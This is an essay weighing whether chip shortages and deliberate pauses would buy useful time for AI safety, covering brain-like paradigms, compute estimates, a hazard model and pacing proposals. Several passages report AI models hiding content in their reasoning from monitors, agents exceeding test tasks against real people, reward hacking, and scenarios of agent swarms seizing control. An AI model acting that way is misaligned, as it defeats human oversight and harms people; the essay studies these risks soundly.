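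Byrnes also expects very little warning. Language models became useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would look unimpressive until it was close to human level, and then a little more research and training would take it far beyond that level. Byrnes estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

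If Byrnes is right, compute limits buy no time. Tens of thousands of groups could afford the hardware, so neither a chip shortage nor inspections of large data centres would stop them. The date would depend on when someone had the idea, and in 2025 Byrnes loosely guessed 5 to 25 years.

### How much computing a brain does

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by Joseph Carlsmith, compares four ways of estimating the answer. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and, in a summary for Open Philanthropy, which published the report, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough. One method, which counts the signals that neurons send each other and the changes involved in learning, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

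A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. Multiplying that by the brain's speed gives the total computation a brain does while a person grows up and learns a profession. The table compares this total with the training run for Grok 4, the largest of known size, and with what 1,000 H100s can do at 40% of full speed.

| Brain's operations per second | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Compared with Grok 4 | Time on 1,000 H100s |
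|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1/50,000 | 7 hours |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/500 | 4 weeks |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1/5 | 8 years |

Even the highest of these totals is less than the compute xAI used for Grok 4. On the central estimate, GPT-4's training run in 2022 already used 20 times as much compute as a human education. So if a computer could learn as efficiently as a person, leading companies have probably had enough hardware for years.

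Byrnes's own figure is near the bottom of the range. Spread over 10⁹ seconds, 2 × 10²² FLOP is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central estimate. Memory is also a problem for the gaming card. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s. A brain-like algorithm would fit on one card only if most of that detail is unnecessary for intelligence.

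The comparison also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain is already the result of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, estimated that all nervous systems over that time performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4. Nobody could repeat that search. Researchers may not need to, because what evolution found has to fit in a genome of less than 800 megabytes, and they can study working brains. But studying brains hasn't yet given them the algorithm, and a small algorithm can still be hard to find.

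Researchers would also need compute to test their ideas. Suppose 1,000 full-length experiments fail before one works. At 10²⁴ FLOP each, they add up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which the New Carlisle site could do in about six weeks. At 10²⁶ each, the same site would need more than 12 years. A compute limit could delay the discovery if the brain's compute is at the high end of the estimated range and small experiments give misleading results. If the central estimate is right, the limit would hardly matter.

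One reader of *Foom and Doom 1* saw no reason to expect anyone to discover the brain's learning algorithm within ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found it. Another reader replied that brain-sized training runs have only recently become cheap. That is a good reply if earlier researchers had the right idea but couldn't test it, but nobody knows whether they had it.

### Why the first version might need a data centre

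Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes beneath the essay. He argued that people will find less efficient forms of a new algorithm before they find the most efficient one. These would first become useful at enormous scale, probably in combination with language models. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

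The first version of a new paradigm might be very inefficient and need, for example, 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. On Carlsmith's central estimate, that is 10²⁷ FLOP, which the biggest data centres can already supply. But only a few companies could build such a system, and governments would know which ones to monitor.

Greenblatt also doubts that a system would pass through the human range as easily as Byrnes thinks. He estimates from AlphaGo Zero, a related program, that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If the first human-level system used all of a company's compute, hardware growing 4-fold a year would provide the rest in two and a half to four years, and hardware growing 2-fold a year would provide it in five to eight. Better algorithms would shorten both periods, but in this case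 a compute limit would still give some extra time for safety work.

How much shorter depends on how inefficient the first version is. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, one reader expects software alone to give a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement before further progress has to wait for new hardware, and worries most about a gain of about 100-fold in six to twelve months. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* argues that if the missing algorithm runs well on ordinary processors, a small group could build superintelligence, but if it needs special hardware, governments might be able to control it as they control nuclear weapons. The essay puts the chance that a start-up could build it with off-the-shelf hardware above 50%, based mostly on gut instinct.

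I think Greenblatt's argument is more likely than Byrnes's to hold for the first useful system, because researchers rarely find the most efficient version of a method first.

Language models followed that pattern. Greenblatt says a 30-page guide could now explain how to build one, but the research behind it took many years.

### Technologies that stalled and then jumped

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points out that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. A proof made with AI arrived in November 2026. The long wait fits his claim that a much-wanted idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but the proof also suggests that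 today's AI can help find such ideas.

Jeffrey Heninger's research for AI Impacts found two technologies that stalled for internal reasons and then grew quickly. One was optical fibre, where engineers measure progress by multiplying the amount of data a cable carries by the distance it travels. Each generation of cable improved quickly and then levelled off, until a new design took over. Most generations needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once and came late. Progress then sped up until it was back on the old trend.

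Particle accelerators went through three such cycles, beginning around 1930, 1945 and 1970. Each time, physicists got less and less from an existing design, and collision energies rose quickly again once they had a new one.

If language models stall in the same way, a new design could quickly make up for the lost years, much as Shulman and Sandberg expected of a late breakthrough. But the new fibre only brought progress back to its old trend, whereas Byrnes predicts a leap far above it. Heninger also chose these cases because they fit this pattern, so they don't show how often a stall ends this way.

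### Whether current methods are enough

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shares Sutskever's view that ideas are the limit again. LeCun says that scaling up language models won't produce human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, is working on models that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a more surprising sceptic, because people often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in favour of scaling. The essay argues that general methods that can make use of more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton thinks language models depend too much on human knowledge, since they learn from a finite supply of human text. He wants AI to learn from its own experience, which would presumably take a lot of compute.

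Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. Transformer reports that he told an interviewer existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, and that there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

Results in 2026 are evidence against the view that language models were about to stall. The models now complete week-long software tasks, and OpenAI's pretraining seems to be improving again. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

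Byrnes hasn't changed his mind and thinks language models still can't work things out over long periods as people do. A reader of his 2026 essay argued that mathematical discoveries very often rearrange familiar ideas around one small new insight, so even a small change to a model could matter a lot. Byrnes replied that this describes only small steps. Mathematicians could quickly understand the unit distance result because it fits ideas they already had, whereas AlphaZero went beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs.

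Another dispute is about learning after training, when a language model's parameters normally stay fixed. A reader of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* pointed to a February 2026 method from the company Sakana that turns a document directly into an update to the model. It is still unclear whether many such updates can add up to years of learning on the job.

The sceptics' case now rests mainly on open-ended work, where METR and OpenAI both find AI much weaker. If the sceptics are wrong and current methods are enough, progress will keep depending on compute, and a shortage of chips can delay it. If they are right, a shortage may only delay better language models, while the arrival of the most dangerous systems depends on new ideas.

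### Safety methods that depend on language models

A new paradigm could also make existing safety work less useful. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, thinks language models may be unusually easy to align. They pick up roughly normal human values from a vast amount of human writing, and developers can then adjust those values. A system that learns only from rewards has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

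Tests before release would also be less informative, because a brain-like system would keep learning. It might lack a dangerous skill when tested and learn it a month later. Byrnes also doubts that such systems could help much with safety research, because by the time they were good enough to help, they would find it easier to invent superintelligence. He thinks researchers should prepare now, while the paradigm still looks irrelevant, by studying how brains learn.

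More reinforcement learning could weaken some of the same methods even without a new paradigm. Developers now monitor models partly by reading their reasoning. That reasoning is still readable, which Byrnes takes as evidence that reinforcement learning hasn't transformed the models. One reader objected that reasoning can stay readable while leaving out what led to the answer. Another reader thought that nobody could say how quickly further reinforcement learning would dilute the good behaviour that models learn earlier.

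If Greenblatt is right that people will combine new algorithms with language models, more of today's safety work will carry over.

### Whether a slowdown draws researchers to alternatives

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that leading companies won't risk much on new paradigms while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion before they try existing proposals and continue from where they left off. The turn to reinforcement learning looks like an example, since it came as larger pretraining runs were disappointing people. McGrew instead says companies paused larger pretraining runs because reasoning offered cheaper gains, and both explanations may be true.

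A chip shortage might give companies less reason to look for a new paradigm than they would have if scaling stopped working. If larger runs still produce better models, companies will keep trying to get chips, though ideas that save compute become more valuable to them. A compute cap would give them more reason to look than a shortage, because they couldn't legally get around it by buying more chips.

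Investors are already funding alternatives to language models, without waiting for a slowdown. AMI Labs, World Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, a reinforcement learning company founded by David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, have each raised about $1 billion or more. Odyssey, which builds world models, has raised $310 million. These sums total only about a third of 1% of a year's spending on AI infrastructure, so even a small shift of money away from language models would multiply the funding for alternatives.

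Campaigns to slow AI could add to this. Byrnes complains that they focus on language models, which lets researchers who want to replace those models present their work as the safe option. He says almost everyone he can think of who does such work already describes it in terms of safety.

A longer delay also leaves more time for someone to find a new paradigm. Alexander estimates the chance with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important idea within t years is

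t / (t + 9).

That gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years and 50% within nine. If compute limits delay the trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to 2035, as Edelman and Ho forecast, the chance of a new paradigm arriving first rises from 31% to 50%. The rule is crude, and a new paradigm might need as much compute as the transformer does.

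## Whether the time gained makes AI safer

If powerful AI takes longer to arrive, safety researchers have more time to prepare for it. How much they achieve in that time depends on what kind of work remains and how dangerous AI already is when the extra time comes.

### Work that more people can't speed up

Some safety work goes faster when more people work on it. A company testing how a model behaves in ten thousand situations can divide the situations among its staff. Other work has to happen in order, because each idea builds on the one before.

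*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) gives a toy example. Suppose it takes 1,000 person-years of research to align AGI, meaning to get it to pursue the goals its developers intend. Researchers can split 900 of those into separate five-year projects, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four projects that take 25 years each, however many people help.

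With these numbers, five extra years can help a lot or not at all. If AGI would otherwise arrive in three years, the delay lets researchers finish the five-year projects but leaves the long ones two-thirds unfinished. If it would arrive in 22 years, the delay lets them finish the long ones too. If it would arrive in 30, they would finish everything without the delay.

Soares doubts that interest in alignment will surge once AI is close to being dangerous. He argues that even a surge might not help enough, because only a handful of calendar years would then remain. That may be enough time to study how models behave, but it may be too little for work that needs new concepts, because sometimes a generation of researchers has to grow up with a flawed theory before anyone sees how to replace it.

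Readers of the essay objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, whereas engineering goes much faster with more people, as it did in wartime. One reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Another reader thought practical methods might be enough without a full theory, if each generation of AI is safe enough to help align the next.

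AI could also shorten the sequential work. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person could do years of theory in months, except when it has to wait for experiments. But OpenAI's agents are still weak at research judgement, which this kind of work needs most. For now, a delay of four to seven years, like those Whitfill and colleagues forecast, would leave time for a great deal of testing but only a fraction of a 25-year project.

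### Time near dangerous capability

Most researchers can do more with a year when they have the relevant models to study. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares learning about alignment from them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. AI Impacts also considers time close to that point more valuable, partly because people will have a clearer idea of what powerful models look like and governments may be readier to act.

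Theoretical work that has to be done in sequence is an exception because it depends less on having a particular model to study, so an early year may be worth as much as a late one.

Nobody chooses when a chip shortage begins. The forecast for OpenAI puts the slowdown around 2028. But according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned the prime minister in November 2026 that AI could greatly speed up AI research as early as 2027. AISI added that a lack of compute might slow this acceleration.

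Some people expect serious danger before 2028. Amodei worried in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks that a swarm could try to overthrow a government in 2027 and might succeed, according to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). If they are right, a slowdown in 2028 would come too late for the first dangerous systems, though it could still delay stronger ones. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive around 2030, the same slowdown would come when extra time is most useful.

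### When an extra month reduces the danger

Slow progress near a dangerous level also exposes people to dangerous systems for longer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) weighs this added exposure against the value of more safety research.

Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. In the model, an AI company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers, and 5% to safety research, and its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control.

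The danger at any moment is

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from every later model. Running a model adds danger for every month it is in use. Advancing adds danger according to how far capability rises, whatever the speed. Slower progress therefore adds to the danger of running models and leaves the danger of advancing unchanged, unless safety research reduces both.

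Suppose a company stops for a short time and then continues exactly as before. Each month of waiting reduces the total danger by about

m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from the current model. At the start of Gan's scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, about 8% of the danger ahead. The value falls as capability rises. After month 15.9, waiting does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and little danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

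This seems to contradict the idea that late time is worth more. Gan tested that idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of what researchers learn at the start is no longer useful by the end. The best time to begin a one-year pause then moved from the start to month 9, but waiting until then lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Even the start of Gan's scenario is late by Amodei's standard, because AI can already do all software engineering by then. So Gan and Amodei can both be right that the most useful time is shortly before AI becomes very dangerous.

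### What a regulator can promise without knowing how well research works

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so Gan asks what a regulator could promise without knowing this. One promise is to cap the monthly hazard at about 1.6% for each of three companies. The other is to limit the delay to 12 months so that a rival doesn't catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, using the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Safety research has to halve that danger about 5.8 times to meet the cap. If all compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months. The two promises allow 30 months, so no rule can keep both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

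Under one policy, the company spends a year using all its compute for safety, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This policy works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value, and at 69% the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed value, the policy of this kind that takes the least from customers needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service.

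All these percentages rest on judgement. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also guessed that strict safety rules would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treated those rules as a one-year pause and calculated that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to give that result. The 8.3% depends on that guess, so it isn't evidence that research works so well. Gan chose the division of compute for illustration. Surveys of AI researchers have produced much lower median estimates of the risk, between 5 and 10%.

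These numbers don't affect the condition under which an extra month helps. They also don't affect the result that, if safety research achieves nothing, doing capability research more slowly with a smaller share of compute makes catastrophe more likely.

### A shortage of chips compared with a pause

In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules, so the paper doesn't cover a compute shortage. Putting slower growth into its equations gives the results below, assuming the slowdown begins at the start of the 18 months and the company keeps dividing its compute as before. The pauses are Gan's own cases, and the last column is calculated from the same equations.

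| What changes | Extra months | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Compute grows half as fast | 4.5 | 71% | 81% |
| Compute stops growing | 14 | 63% | 91% |
| One-year pause at the start, usual safety research | 12 | 40% | 76% |
| One-year pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety | 12 | 15% | 76% |

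A complete halt in compute growth adds more time than either pause but reduces the risk much less. A pause adds all its time at the start, when the current model is least dangerous and new knowledge can protect people from every later model. The halt spreads the extra time over the whole period, including the most dangerous part. A pause also frees half the company's chips for safety research, while the halt frees none.

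If safety research achieves nothing, the shortage makes matters considerably worse, because dangerous models are in use for longer before the period ends. Gan assumes that the danger stops then, for instance because the final AI helps control its successors.

The table probably makes a shortage look better than it would be. In Gan's basic model, the growth of safety knowledge depends on safety research's share of compute, not on the number of chips, so a shortage slows capability research but not safety research. If safety researchers also need more chips each year, for example to run larger experiments, a shortage would slow them too.

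### Competition and rivals

A company that is short of chips may also give safety research a smaller share of them. In Gan's model, cutting the share from 5% to 2.5% slows the growth of safety knowledge by only 15%, and cutting the share to zero slows that growth by half. The effects are this small because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and comes from sources such as watching models in use. For a team that tests new training methods on large models, losing half its chips could slow progress much more.

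Competition makes such cuts tempting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting. A chip shortage eases part of this problem because it slows several companies at once, even if they don't trust each other. But it also makes each chip more valuable, so a company gives up more by using one for safety.

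Rivals can also narrow the gap during a shortage. Copying existing models takes much less compute than building better ones, so a shortage may slow followers less than leaders. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. AI Impacts warns that a cap on training compute can use up the leaders' advantage and leave more companies near the frontier. Governments would then have to make sure that more companies were careful, including some with less money for safety.

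### More time for governments and inspectors

Governments probably benefit more reliably from a slowdown than researchers do, because laws and treaties take time regardless of the supply of chips. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

AI's abilities can grow a lot while a law is being passed. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in less than five months. If a law takes two years to pass and the doubling time is five months, the tasks AI can complete become about 28 times as long in those two years. If a shortage of compute stretched the doubling time to ten months, they would become about five times as long,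 and the law would be less out of date when it took effect.

Some of the relevant work is already under way. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to get countries to agree on human control of AI, and AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks of its November letter. A slowdown in 2028 would come too late to help draft these, but it could give governments time to enforce them.

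Inspectors also have an easier job while powerful AI needs a lot of hardware. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 32,000 H100 chips for three months, at 40% of full speed. That takes a large building with a large power supply. A run of 10²⁰ FLOP takes one H100 about three days, and nobody could watch every machine able to do that. AI Impacts points out that runs above any given size get harder to monitor as the world's compute grows, though monitoring methods may also improve. Slower compute growth gives inspectors more time before a dangerous run fits into an ordinary data centre. This advantage would disappear if someone found an AI paradigm that needs few chips.

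Gan cites research suggesting that inspectors can detect large amounts of compute and tell training apart from serving customers. Safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, because both may involve training models and studying the results. Governments could therefore enforce a limit on training more easily than a rule that 25% of compute must go to safety.

### How fast safety methods are improving

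Some safety methods are getting worse as AI improves. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop the second model before it does harm. In May 2026 AISI warned that this kind of oversight was likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

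*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests before release, newer models more often solved hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and were better at hiding something in their reasoning when asked to. So a year of research doesn't always add a year's worth of safety, because part of it goes to replacing methods that no longer work as well. This resembles the loss of early knowledge in Gan's model. It also gives slower capability progress a further benefit, since existing methods would last longer.

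The time researchers expect to have also affects which projects they choose. A team that expects dangerous AI within two years has little reason to start a project that needs ten. If compute growth slows unexpectedly in 2028, such teams may have spent 2027 on short projects and will have time they didn't plan for. If they could count on the slowdown, some could start longer projects now.

### Slowdowns that people choose

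People can also choose to slow down and decide beforehand how to use the time. AISI did this on a small scale in 2026. In August, AI agents in one of its cyber tests went beyond their task and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It resumed most testing around 1 October.

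Anthropic similarly delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation instead. It might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will first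 try a 14-day wait, which could get longer over time.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improving AI would reach the most dangerous level after six more generations. With one wait per generation, waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company can continue capability research with its older models during each wait.

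A wait of this kind gives researchers time with the newest model before anyone uses it to build the next, which is when Amodei thinks they learn most. Gan's results are less encouraging for a rule that makes companies do capability research with the model they had many months earlier. Across ten versions of the scenario, the rule's effect ranged from a 12-point rise in the chance of catastrophe to a 36-point fall, because much of the delay comes late, when the models in use are most dangerous. A one-year pause that moved research compute to safety reduced the chance in all ten, by 21 to 68 points. However, Gan's delay is much longer than 90 days, and Gan's model leaves out the possibility that researchers find a fault during the wait and withdraw the new AI.

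A rule also has to work in practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that gaming risk reports would be hard for a determined company, and complains that outside evaluators aren't getting all the access companies promised. A shortage of chips would still limit a company that wrote misleading reports.

In a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI as saying it hoped to contribute. Christiano goes further and thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and rules they would need to stop later.

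A chip shortage can't replace such tools, because it ends when factories catch up with demand, whether or not AI is safe by then. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes restraining capabilities from making progress in safety and from evaluating risk. A shortage provides only restraint, but if it came early enough, governments could use the time to build the means for a slowdown they control.
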